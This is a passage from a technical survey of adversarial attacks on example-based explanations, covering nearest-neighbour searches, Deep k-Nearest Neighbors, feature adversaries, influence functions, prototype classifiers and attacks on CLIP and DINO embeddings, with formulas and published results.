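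Wide separation between classes still doesn't protect the label of the nearest raw neighbour. The label's safety depends on how much closer the nearest image is than the nearest image with a different label. We can roughly estimate this gap from the last column, which uses random labels. With ten classes assigned at random, the nearest image has a different label about nine times in ten, so the column is close to the average distance to the nearest image of any class. On CIFAR-10 that distance is 0.475, and the average distance to the nearest image from another class is 0.479. The average gap is about 0.004, but the triangle inequality guarantees the label only when the gap exceeds 2 × 0.031 = 0.062. When the gap is smaller, an attack may or may not succeed.

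Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, calculated the exact L2 change needed to alter the label of the nearest raw neighbour. Over 100 correctly classified test images, it averaged 1.491 on MNIST and 1.128 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They also compared the raw nearest neighbour with a small neural network under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.1. On MNIST, the nearest neighbour's label was wrong for 27.06% of images and the network's for 81.68%. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 78.25% and 81.85%, so raw distance gave almost no advantage there, partly because the nearest neighbour mislabelled 23.47% of the unaltered images, compared with the network's 9.36%.

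Yang and colleagues also estimated how much networks stretch small changes. For each test image, they searched within the budget for the largest change in the class scores, summed over all classes, per unit of L∞ change in the image. On CIFAR-10, this averaged 425.71 for an ordinarily trained network and 13.05 for one trained with a strong version of TRADES, which penalises a network when its output changes under small perturbations. Under attack, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 93.81% to 0%, and the TRADES network's from 84.46% to 48.58%. These measurements concern the class scores, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden layers.

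Voráček and Hein provide more direct evidence. They built a classifier that stores learned examples in the representation space of AlexNet, an older image network, and labels each input by the closest one. It classified 80.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy under attack depended on how much the attacker could change each colour value:

| Largest change to any value | Accuracy |
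|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49% |
| 2/255 | 23% |
| 4/255 | 2% |
| 8/255 | 0% |

With a pixel budget of 4/255, half the common one, the attacker could change the image so that its closest stored example had the wrong label, and this worked for almost every image. The same classifier was much harder to fool when the budget instead limited how far the image could move in AlexNet's representation. The stored examples were therefore reasonably well separated, and the classifier was vulnerable mainly because small pixel changes moved the representation so far.

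One reason for this sensitivity is that training data vary in only some of the directions in which an input can change. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves, for a simple kind of two-layer network, that the unused directions don't reduce accuracy on ordinary data but do make the network more vulnerable to changes along them. Suppose a corner pixel is black, with the value 0, in every training image. The weights attached to that pixel may then keep their random starting values, because the training data give no reason to adjust them. They have no effect on ordinary images, where the pixel is black, but they do when an attacker brightens it.

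High sensitivity is avoidable. Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r classifies every input correctly, even after any change of up to r. Their function measures the distance from the input to each class and divides it by r. The result doesn't make an ordinary nearest-neighbour search safe, because the function uses the distance to every possible member of a class, and a real tool has only the training records.

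### Intrinsic dimension and the cost of changing a ranking

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, work out how far an attacker must move an input to bring a chosen record to the top of the ranking. The answer depends on the local intrinsic dimension, which measures how quickly the number of records grows with distance from a point. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn record lies within distance r of the point. The local intrinsic dimension m is the value that

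r · F′(r) / F(r)

approaches as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) grows as r squared, then m = 2, even if each record is a list of thousands of numbers. Records scattered over a flat sheet inside a 3,072-dimensional space would be one such case.

The attacker picks a target record that is expected to be the input's k-th nearest neighbour and moves the input straight towards it. For a very large training set, the target becomes the expected nearest neighbour once the input has covered slightly more than this fraction of the distance:

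1 − (2k)^(−2/m)

For the 100th neighbour, the fraction is about 30% when m = 30 and about 10% when m = 100. The theorem applies only when the fraction is below one half.

Such a short move can be enough because many records are almost equally far from the input. When m = 30, the 100th neighbour is typically only about 17% farther away than the nearest. Suppose the nearest record is at distance 10 and the target is at 11.7, in a direction at right angles to it. Moving the input 1.6 towards the target reduces the target's distance to 10.1 and increases the other record's distance to √(10² + 1.6²) ≈ 10.13, so the target is now the closer of the two.

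The theorem assumes Euclidean distance, smoothly distributed distances, and a local intrinsic dimension that varies continuously around the input. It describes what happens on average as the training set grows without limit. Amsaleg and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee a successful perturbation for every input in a fixed dataset.

Their experiments mostly support the trend. On a billion image descriptors produced by SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing parts of an image, only 22 of 10,000 inputs needed a larger move than the formula gives. On deep-network features from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, many inputs needed a larger move, which the researchers attribute to the much smaller size of these datasets. Even there, the necessary move became smaller as the intrinsic dimension rose. *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020)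 extends the analysis to attacks that push a record down the ranking, as an attacker would do to hide an inconvenient example.

Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, a co-author of both papers, later found that the 2020 theorem was too strong. It states that a move of the calculated size is certain to succeed, but he proves that it succeeds only with a certain probability. He studies an attacker who moves a stored record towards a fixed input, and extends the analysis to moving the input towards a record. To lift a record from rank k to rank j in a very large dataset, the attacker typically has to cover a fraction of the distance close to

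1 − (j/k)^(1/m) ≈ ln(k/j) / m

where the approximation holds for large m. Moving from rank 100 to rank 10 takes about 7.4% of the distance when m = 30 and about 3.8% when m = 60. Starting from rank 1,000 instead, with m = 30, takes about 14%. Doubling the intrinsic dimension roughly halves the cost, while starting ten times lower in the ranking only doubles it.

Furon tested this model on six datasets. The local intrinsic dimension was often above 30 for CIFAR and ImageNet features, which were vectors of 2,048 numbers. It was often below 5 in three collections whose vectors had about 100 numbers. Vector length only weakly predicted the dimension, since another collection with vectors of similar length had higher values.

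The formula assumes that all distances from an input follow the same distribution, which may be false when a dataset contains near copies of the input. These copies are much closer to the input than the other records are, so displacing them takes a larger change than the formula predicts. An explanation that shows a near copy should therefore be harder to disturb than one that shows five loosely similar records.

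These formulas describe movement in the space where the tool measures distance. To move a representation, the attacker has to change the input, and L limits how far the representation can move per unit of change. Suppose the target's representation is 10 away and the attacker has to cover 7.4% of that distance, or 0.74. The input must change by at least 0.74 if L = 1, but a change of 0.037 might be enough if L = 20. Furon notes that this is only a lower limit, because there may be no image whose representation lies at the desired point. However, the attacker doesn't need to reach that exact point, since any altered image that ranks the target high enough will work.

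## What do the examples show when an attack changes the prediction?

When an attack changes the prediction, the nearest neighbours by pixels mostly stay the same, while those at the last hidden layer usually switch to the new class. A pixel search for the panda photograph labelled "gibbon" returns much the same images as before the attack, because the pixels have barely changed. If those images were pandas, the user sees pandas under the label "gibbon". A search on the last hidden layer will probably return gibbons, which match the label but don't look like the photograph. The neighbours at early layers fall between these two results and often include several classes.

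Raw neighbours contradict the wrong label only if they belong to the true class. They usually do for handwritten digits but often don't for photographs, as Yadav and Chaudhuri's first-layer results suggest. A user who sees a frog and a truck beside a photograph labelled "cat" therefore can't conclude that someone has attacked it.

The last-layer neighbours don't always switch to the wrong class either. In most classifiers, the score for each class is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, and an attack succeeds as soon as the wrong class has the highest score. If an attack changes the prediction from panda to gibbon but moves the representation only just past the boundary between the two classes, the nearest examples may still be pandas. If the attack moves the representation further past the boundary, the nearest examples become gibbons.

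### Where the attacked representation goes

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, measured this movement in three image classifiers. They altered each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images ten times, each time targeting one of the ten classes with the lowest predicted probability. They measured how far each altered image's representation at the last convolutional layer was from those of real images in its own class and in the target class.

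| Network | Relative distance to own class | Relative distance to target class |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 |

An ordinary image of the original class would average 1 in both columns. In ResNet-18, the altered images were 34% farther from their original class than its members usually are from one another, and 24% closer to the target class than those members usually are. The two columns use different baselines, so they don't show which class the altered images ended up closer to. The values are also averages over whole classes, so they show the direction of movement but not which records a tool would display.

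The study also suggests why the new neighbours look so unlike the input. One unit in VGG-16 responded to bird heads in real photographs. Among the altered images, it responded to other objects that the network now labelled as birds, but not to real birds that the network now labelled as something else. Two images have similar representations when they activate the same units to a similar degree, so an attack that activates the "bird head" unit in an image without a bird can bring that image's representation closer to those of real birds.

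### What each explanation keeps and loses

The pandas and the gibbons can both be correct answers, because the two searches answer different questions.

The raw neighbours remain stable, within the distance bounds given earlier. They were never faithful to the model, because the search doesn't use it. After the attack, they also stop being a plausible justification for the label, because pandas don't support "gibbon". That mismatch may help a user decide whether to trust the model.

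The last-layer neighbours remain faithful in a limited sense, because they still show where the model has placed the input. They are no longer stable, but that isn't clearly a fault, because the model's own behaviour has changed too. If the tool had kept showing pandas, it would have misdescribed the computation. The neighbours will seem plausible to a user who checks only that the labels agree, but a user who compares the pictures will notice the mismatch, at least when the subject is as easy to recognise as a panda.

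Last-layer neighbours still don't reveal why the model made the mistake. They are more helpful with ordinary errors, as an example from Papernot and McDaniel shows. A ResNet classifier gave the label "basketball" to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten basketball training images closest to it at the last hidden layer. These showed players with a ball of similar colour, often in the air near the top of the picture, which suggested that the ball had contributed to the error. When they cropped the ball out, the label changed to "racket", and the nearest training images with that label showed tennis players, mostly dressed in white, on green lawns.

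When a model misclassifies an image that has not been attacked, the image and its neighbours may share a visible feature, and a person can test whether that feature contributed to the error. After an adversarial attack, the activations the image shares with its neighbours come from the perturbation, which none of the training images contains. A user who looks for a common feature may still find one, such as dark fur, and wrongly blame it for the error.

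Early-layer neighbours depend on only the first few layers of the model. They are therefore harder for an attack to change than last-layer neighbours, as the layer-by-layer results below show, but they also explain less of the final prediction.

### Feature adversaries

In the attacks described so far, the attacker chooses a label and the neighbours change as a side effect. A feature adversary is an altered image whose maker has aimed at the representation directly. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced the method. The attacker starts with a source image x, picks any other image g as the guide, and looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

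‖h(x + δ) − h(g)‖²  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ < ε

where h is the representation at a chosen layer. An optimiser adjusts the pixels step by step to bring the two representations together, and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The formula contains no label.

Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and limited changes to 10 brightness levels out of 255. At that limit, the researchers saw negligible distortion and no trace of the guide in the altered images. They attacked the last hidden layer for 100 random pairs of images. The network assigned the guide's label to the altered image in 95% of cases and never assigned the source's label.

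The representation moved much further at the last hidden layer than at an early one. The table gives the remaining distance between the altered image and the guide as a share of the original distance between the source and the guide.

| Budget (levels out of 255) | Second convolutional layer | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
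| 25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

If the altered image also acquires the guide's neighbours, a nearest-neighbour explanation will show those neighbours as its examples. Sabour and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours of the altered image with those of the guide, leaving out the guide itself, for 100 pairs on each of six networks. All three neighbours were the same in 71% of cases on CaffeNet, 87% on GoogLeNet and 91% on a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. At least two of the three were the same in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the network.

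An attacker can therefore largely choose which records the user sees by picking a guide with suitable neighbours. If the guide is itself a training record, the tool will probably show it too, since the altered image lies so close to it. But the attacker can't select the records one at a time, because the tool returns whatever surrounds the guide.

A feature adversary and an ordinary label attack affect the network's internal activations differently. The researchers divided the number of units active for both the source and the altered image by the number active for either.

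| CaffeNet layer | Ordinary label attack | Feature adversary |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 94% | 78% |
| Third convolutional | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth convolutional | 70% | 33% |
| Last hidden | 39% | 12% |

In both columns, the altered image closely resembles the source at the first layer and resembles it less at deeper layers, so a search at the first layer would probably return neighbours similar to the source's own. At the last layer, the feature adversary has almost nothing in common with the source, while the label attack keeps more than a third of the active units. The label attack also left the image's representation some distance from its nearest neighbour. A tool that displays only a ranking would hide this distance, because it ranks some record first however far away that record is.

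Feature adversaries also work on untrained networks, so training doesn't fully explain the weakness. On a version of CaffeNet with random weights, a budget of 10 levels still brought the last-layer representation to within 26% of its original distance from the guide. With random orthonormal weights, the figure was 12%, as good as on the trained network. The attack evidently also depends on the network's nonlinear behaviour, because perturbations computed from a linear approximation of the network around the source image removed no more than about a fifth of the distance.

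The attack sometimes failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, unless the allowed change was so large that traces of the guide became visible. Images altered to fool one network fooled other networks 54% of the time on average, but those networks usually did not give them the guide's label. A tool that used a different network's representations would therefore probably not show the neighbours the attacker intended.

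### Searching at every layer

If early layers stay close to the truth and late layers don't, a tool could search all of them and compare the results. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, the method by Papernot and McDaniel, does this and also makes its own prediction from the neighbours. For a trained network and a new input, it works as follows:

1. Run the input through the network and record its representation at every layer.
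2. At each layer, find the 75 training records with the most similar representations, by cosine similarity. The search is approximate, to save time.
3. Collect the labels of those records.
4. For each possible label, count the neighbours, across all layers, that have a different label.
5. Compare each count with the counts for a set of held-out records, and predict the label that the neighbours support best.

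Comparing the counts with held-out records also gives a credibility score, meant to flag inputs that the training data don't support. Ties aside, the prediction amounts to a vote in which every neighbour at every layer counts equally.

Suppose a network has four layers and each layer's 75 nearest neighbours vote, for a total of 300 votes. After an attack, 70 neighbours have the true label at the first layer, 60 at the second, 30 at the third and none at the fourth. The true label wins with 160 votes, even though the network predicts the wrong class and every last-layer neighbour has that wrong label.

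Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST, SVHN and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. They used three attacks on the underlying network: the single-step fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a change with a very small L2 norm that alters the predicted label. The table shows the share of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

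| Dataset | Attack | Network alone | With neighbours at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| MNIST | Single-step | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | Iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | None | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| SVHN | Single-step | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | Iterative | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | None | 93.4% | 93.6% |
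| GTSRB | Single-step | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | Iterative | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The neighbours recovered most of the correct labels after the Carlini-Wagner attack but few after the iterative one. This is probably because the Carlini-Wagner attack stops soon after the label changes, when many neighbours still belong to the true class. The iterative attack can use its whole budget to push the representation further into the wrong class. The examples a user sees therefore depend on how far the attack moved the representation, even when the predicted label is the same.

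On the traffic signs, Papernot and McDaniel also counted the number of different labels among the 75 neighbours at each layer. The number fell with depth for both unaltered and attacked images, as the network sorted its inputs into classes. At the lower layers, the attacked images had neighbours from more classes than the unaltered ones did. Together with the recovered labels, this suggests that an attacked image's neighbours change gradually, from a mix that includes many from the true class to a group in which most have the wrong label by the last layers.

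These three attacks targeted the network. Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the neighbours, using feature adversaries at the first layer with the closest input from another class, measured at that layer, as the guide. They reasoned that wrong-class neighbours at the first layer would lead to wrong neighbours at later layers. The attack changed the method's prediction for 19.6% of MNIST images at an L∞ budget of 0.3 and 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Many of the successful images had become ambiguous to a person or now showed the wrong digit, so the explanation no longer conflicted with the picture.

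### Pixel neighbours and deep neighbours under attack

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found a much more effective attack. Only the k nearest training records vote, so moving the input slightly closer to a record usually changes nothing, and an attacker has no gradient to follow. They replaced this sharp cutoff with a smooth curve, so that every small move towards records of the wrong class improved the attacker's score. For the deep version, they added up the scores from all four layers.

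They attacked a plain nearest-neighbour search on MNIST pixels and their own implementation of the deep method.

| | Pixels only | Every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 95.74% | 98.83% |
| Accuracy after the L2 attack | 9.89% | 0.00% |
| Mean L2 change when the attack succeeded | 6.565 | 2.164 |
| Accuracy after the L∞ attack, budget 0.2 | 85.14% | 17.44% |

Fooling the pixel search took about three times as large a change as fooling the deep search. The L2 and L∞ results are consistent. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing each by at most 0.2 moves the image an L2 distance of at most √784 × 0.2 = 5.6. That is less than the average change the L2 attack needed against the pixel search, but well above the 2.164 it needed against the deep search.

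The comparison doesn't establish how large the true difference is. Both attacks are heuristic, so when one fails, a smaller or better-aimed change might still have worked. Under the older feature-adversary attack at the same L∞ budget, the deep method kept an accuracy of 88.91% and would have looked slightly more robust than the pixel search, at 85.14%. A better attack on pixels could likewise lower the 85.14%. There is some reason to expect this. Wang, Liu and colleagues used an exact calculation and found that altering the label of the single nearest MNIST image took an average change of only 1.491. Overturning a vote among many neighbours should take more than that, but perhaps not over four times as much.

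The two classifiers also had different accuracies before the attack, and the pixel search used Euclidean distance while the deep one used cosine similarity. The average L2 changes include only successful attacks, and the attack failed on nearly a tenth of the images with the pixel method but on none with the deep method. The experiment measured when the winning label changed, but an explanation could change much earlier, because a tool might replace all the images it displays with others of the same class.

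Sitawarin and Wagner also displayed the five nearest training images at each of the four layers for one handwritten 6. Before the attacks, all 20 were sixes. After the attacks that turned the prediction into a 5, most of the neighbours were fives. Those at the first layer were still mainly sixes, while almost all of those at the last layer were fives. Some of the L2 attacks had partly erased the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 5, which made the digit ambiguous. The L∞ attacks spread their changes over the whole image and left it recognisable as a 6.

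### Large pretrained encoders

More recent evidence comes from pretrained encoders, large networks that turn an image or a text into an embedding for other systems to use. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, and places an image close to text that describes it. The DINO models learned from images alone. Many systems built on these encoders have no separate classifier and return the record with the closest embedding, so the nearest neighbour is both the prediction and the evidence for it.

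Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, tested two visual place recognition systems built on DINOv2, SuperVLAD and BoQ. Each estimates a photograph's location by finding the most similar image in a database of known locations. On four collections of unaltered photographs, the top image showed the right place for 68.9% to 92.3% of queries with SuperVLAD and 74.5% to 93.7% with BoQ. The researchers then altered the query photographs in 20 small steps, each pushing the embedding away from the closest correct image and towards the closest wrong ones. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, the top image was correct for none of the queries with SuperVLAD and at most 0.2% with BoQ.

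At the study's resolution, an attack within this budget can change the pixel distance between the query and any database image by at most about 2.2. By comparison, two images of that size whose pixel values all differ by 0.2 are about 112 apart. The nearest neighbours in raw pixels could therefore have changed only where several database images were almost equally close to the query. The attacker had full access to the model and the database embeddings, which is the most favourable case for an attack. The study counted only whether the top image showed the right place, so some of the wrong images may have looked much like the query.

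*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders on image triplets in which people had decided which of two images looked more like a third. This is a nearest-neighbour search with only two candidates. On unaltered images, DINO's choice matched people's 90.2% of the time, and the choices of two standard CLIP models matched 81.7% and 85.1% of the time. After a change of up to 4/255 to the third image, these rates fell to 1.1% for DINO and 0.0% for both CLIP models. Guessing would give 50%, so the attack made the encoders choose the image that people found less similar almost every time.

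An attacker can also choose which wrong answer the model gives. *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips* (Niccoli, Becattini and Seidenari, 2026) attacks GeoCLIP, a model that estimates where a photograph was taken, to protect the privacy of people who post photographs online. GeoCLIP compares the image's embedding with the embeddings of GPS coordinates, so the neighbours are locations rather than images. For each photograph, the attack picks a random false location more than 2,500 km from the true one. It works towards that location through a series of intermediate ones, keeping the most promising perturbations at each stage.

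The table gives the share of about 3,000 photographs that GeoCLIP placed within a given distance of the true location.

| Distance from true location | Unaltered | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 14.11% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| 25 km | 34.47% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| 200 km | 50.65% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| 750 km | 69.67% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| 2,500 km | 83.82% | 1.03% | 0.73% |

GeoCLIP placed 93.43% of the altered photographs within 1 km of the false location the attacker chose when the perturbation limit was 2/255, and 98.93% when it was 4/255. It placed only 14.11% of unaltered photographs within 1 km of their true locations.

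The same altered photographs also caused errors in systems that the attacker had not used to make them. One was Img2Loc, which retrieves similar images with known locations and passes their coordinates to a language model. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, Img2Loc placed 24.52% of the photographs within 2,500 km of the true location, compared with 55.52% after another attack with the same budget. Niccoli and colleagues report the final locations but not which images Img2Loc retrieved, so the errors may have come from the retrieval, the language model or both.

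A nearly blank image can be close to a chosen target in these embeddings. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white image, proposed random changes to single colour values, and kept each change that brought the embedding closer to the target. After 50,000 proposals, they had altered an average of 0.29% of the values for CLIP and 0.61% for DINOv3. The intended target was the closest of 1,000 possible targets to the resulting image in 94.1% of cases for CLIP and 85.8% for DINOv3. The CLIP targets were captions such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name, while each DINOv3 target was the average embedding of 50 real photographs of a class. When they changed the same number of values at random, the result stayed near chance.

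These images show that a match in representation is a poor guide to what a person would see. They don't show how easily an attacker could alter a particular explanation, because they aren't small changes to real photographs. The nearly blank images also displaced real ones when the researchers added them to collections of up to 1.28 million images. If someone slipped such an image into a training set, a tool could display an almost empty white square as its best example.

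Text embeddings can also move after a very small edit. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) let an attacker change single characters in the text given to CLIP. After one well-chosen change, a standard CLIP model sorted only 44.5% of news texts into the right topic, compared with 63.3% for a version trained to resist such edits. When the attacker could change two characters in a search query, the resistant versions found the right images 10 percentage points more often on average. A search by shared words is harder to disturb this way, because changing one character usually removes one matching word from the query, or two if it deletes the space between them, and the rest of the text still matches the same documents.

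## Can the examples be changed while the prediction stays the same?

The examples can be changed while the prediction stays the same, at least for some methods. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked influence functions, which rank training examples by their estimated effect on the loss. They altered photographs of flowers too slightly for a person to notice, and most of the top-ranked examples changed while the predicted label stayed the same. Similar attacks work on classifiers that compare each input with stored examples. A plain nearest-neighbour search over representations is probably vulnerable too, but nobody seems to have published a direct test. Neighbours in the raw input space are as hard to change as before, because the distance bounds derived earlier don't depend on the label.

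### The attack as an optimisation

Let R(x) be the ranking of the training records for input x, and f(x) the predicted label. In symbols, the attacker's task is to

maximise D(R(x), R(x + δ))  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε  and  f(x + δ) = f(x)

where D measures how much two rankings differ, for example by counting the displayed records that disappear. A count gives the attacker no gradient to follow, the same problem that Sitawarin and Wagner faced with votes. The attacker can instead work on the scores behind the ranking, which change smoothly, and push down those of the records on display until others overtake them.

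### The influence formula and the one-step attack

The influence of a training record z on a test input x is

I(z, x) = −g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(x) and g(z) are the gradients of the loss on x and on z with respect to the model's parameters. H is the Hessian of the average training loss, a matrix that describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. If I is negative, giving the record z more weight in training would reduce the loss on x, so z supports the model's output. The strongest supporters are the records with the largest g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

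Only g(x) depends on the test input. H and g(z) come from the training data and the finished model, so an attacker who alters the input can treat them as constants. The attacker computes v = H⁻¹ g(z) once for each record, and the record's support for the output is then the dot product g(x)ᵀv. To reduce the support of the top three records, Ghorbani and colleagues take a single step:

δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓ [g(x)ᵀ(v₁ + v₂ + v₃)])

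This step has the same form as the fast gradient sign method, except that it lowers the support of three records instead of raising the loss. It is the best possible step if support changes linearly within the budget, which is only approximately true.

Every record's score depends on the same g(x), so an attack on a few records affects the whole list. Suppose g(x) = (3, 1) and three records have the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0.5, 1) and C = (0, 2). Their scores are 3, 2.5 and 2. If an attack on A changes g(x) to (2, 1.5), the scores become 2, 2.5 and 3, which reverses the order.

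The formula for δ does not require the predicted label to stay the same. The attack can still preserve the label because the direction that changes the influences fastest can differ from the one that changes the prediction fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these directions for their test images and concluded that they can be perpendicular.

### Roses and sunflowers

The experiment used Inception v3, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. Ghorbani and colleagues froze every layer except the last and trained that one on 1,000 images to tell roses from sunflowers. The network reached 97.5% validation accuracy. They then attacked 200 test images, changing each pixel by up to 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255.

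On average, only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five after the attack. Across the whole training set, the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random changes had much less effect, reducing the average rank correlation only to 0.8 at a budget of about 10 levels.

In one case, the attack made the network more confident in its correct prediction of "sunflower". The three most influential training images had shown sunflowers and yellow petals, but after the attack the most influential images were pink and red roses. In another case, the attack almost completely reversed the ranking of the training images, so those that had most supported the prediction now counted most strongly against it.

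The test used only two classes and one network. The attack took one step and aimed at three records, so an attack with more steps might have replaced more of the list.

When training adjusts only the last layer, g(x) is the residual (the predicted probabilities minus the label) multiplied by the last hidden layer's representation, h(x). With two classes and an unchanged label, the residual can change in size but not direction. A change in its size multiplies every score by the same positive factor, so the order of the examples can change only if h(x) changes.

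A change in the influences doesn't prove that the representation neighbours changed too. H⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which the training loss curves only slightly. A small movement of h(x) in such a direction could change the influences greatly without bringing h(x) much closer to any other record.

Ghorbani and colleagues partly blame the number of input features. They show that in a one-layer model with weights w, the relative change in g(x) is proportional to wᵀδ. The attacker can raise this to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For weights of a fixed overall length, this sum tends to grow with the number of features, as the stretching factor did in the earlier example of adding up features. But every entry of g(x) in this model changes by the same proportion, so the influence scores keep their order unless their signs reverse. The calculation therefore explains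 why the scores are so sensitive, but not why different images come to rank highest.

### Steering representation neighbours within a class

The same aim applies to a search for representation neighbours. The attacker picks a training record t that the model gives the same label as the input, and solves

minimise ‖h(x + δ) − h(t)‖² + λ · J(x + δ, y)  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where y is the current label, J is the loss, and λ sets how much weight the attacker puts on keeping that label. The first term is the one that Sabour and colleagues used for feature adversaries. If it becomes small enough, the tool will show t and the records around it. An attacker could use this to hide a doubtful case, such as a training scan with a disputed diagnosis, behind clear ones with the same label.

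At the last hidden layer of most networks, the goals of changing the examples and keeping the prediction hardly conflict. Each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so the region where one class has the highest score is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. If h(x) and h(t) are both in the region for "benign", an attack that moved the representation in a straight line from h(x) to h(t) would never change the label.

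The attacker also has many directions to choose from. With ten classes, the predicted probabilities depend on nine differences between class scores. If the last hidden layer has 512 units, the representation can move in 503 independent directions without changing the probabilities.

Suppose a layer has two units and only the first affects the class scores. The input's representation is (2, 0.1), and two training records are at A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1).

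| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Input's representation | (2, 0.1) | (2, −0.1) |
| Distance to A | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| Distance to B | 1.49 | 1.35 |
| First unit, which decides the label | 2 | 2 |

The nearest record changes from A to B, and the model's output doesn't change at all. Cosine similarity gives the same result.

These arguments describe movement in the representation, but the attacker can only change the input and may not be able to move the representation in every direction within the perturbation budget. A record from the same class should be no harder to reach than the guide images Sabour and colleagues used, since its representation usually starts closer. A direct test would count how many of the displayed records change under this attack while the predicted label stays the same, but no published study reports that count.

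### Classifiers built on prototypes

The closest published tests involve models that use examples to make their predictions. A prototype classifier compares each input with prototypes, which are stored examples or parts of examples, and calculates the label from these comparisons. One might therefore expect the explanation and the label to change together.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, showed that an attack can change the examples without changing the prediction. One of their targets was PrototypeDL, which measures the distance from an input's representation to each of 15 prototypes of handwritten digits and feeds all 15 distances into a final layer. Their attack increased the distances to prototypes of the correct digit and reduced the distances to the other prototypes, with a penalty for changing the predicted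 label.

Before the attack, the nearest prototype to one image of a 2 was another 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the nearest was a 0, at 0.94, while the two prototypes of a 2 were 1.12 and 1.29 away. The network still labelled the image as a 2, so a user would have read that it is a 2 because it looks like a 0. Across the test set, almost every image was closer to the prototypes of its own digit than to those of any other digit before the attack. Afterwards, the distances to own-digit prototypes and to other-digit prototypes had almost the same distribution.

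The other target was SENN, which multiplies learned concepts by coefficients and adds up the results, and uses training examples to illustrate each concept. Zheng and colleagues altered images of one digit to move their concept values towards those of a different digit without changing the predicted label. In one case, they gave a 9 concept values similar to those of a 2. The attacked images typically ended up closer to an image of another digit than unaltered images are to their nearest neighbour of the same digit.

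Both experiments used an L∞ budget of 0.3. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is three times the budget given earlier as common for handwritten digits, so the changes may have been visible.

The designers of these models tried to make the explanations stable, but their condition applied only to the coefficients. In PrototypeDL the coefficients are constants, so they always satisfy it. The condition doesn't limit how far the concepts or distances can move when the input changes, and the attack succeeded by moving them.

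Vadillo and colleagues note that some researchers attribute attacks on explanations to a gap between the explanation and the prediction, but they leave open whether this applies to models that learn to predict and explain together. PrototypeDL suggests that it can, because a person looks at the nearest prototype while the label depends on the distances to all 15. The nearest prototype can therefore change without changing the label.

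Later prototype models compare parts of images. ProtoPNet, for example, might classify a bird by matching its head to the head of a bird in the training set. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) describes the "Head on Stomach" problem, in which an attacker perturbs an image until a prototype matches an arbitrary patch elsewhere in it. This attack changes the location of the match, whereas Zheng's attack on PrototypeDL changes which prototype matches best.

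### Is the method at fault, or the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues raise an important objection to their own result. A heat map measures how sensitive the network is at one input. The attack changes the input, and the new map correctly measures the sensitivity at the new input. The two maps differ because the network behaves differently at the two inputs, so the network is fragile and the method works correctly.

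This argument is about heat maps, but it also applies well to the flower experiment. Only the last layer was trained, so the loss is convex and influence functions estimate the effect of retraining fairly accurately. The model's prediction for the altered sunflower image therefore probably depended on different training images than its prediction for the original.

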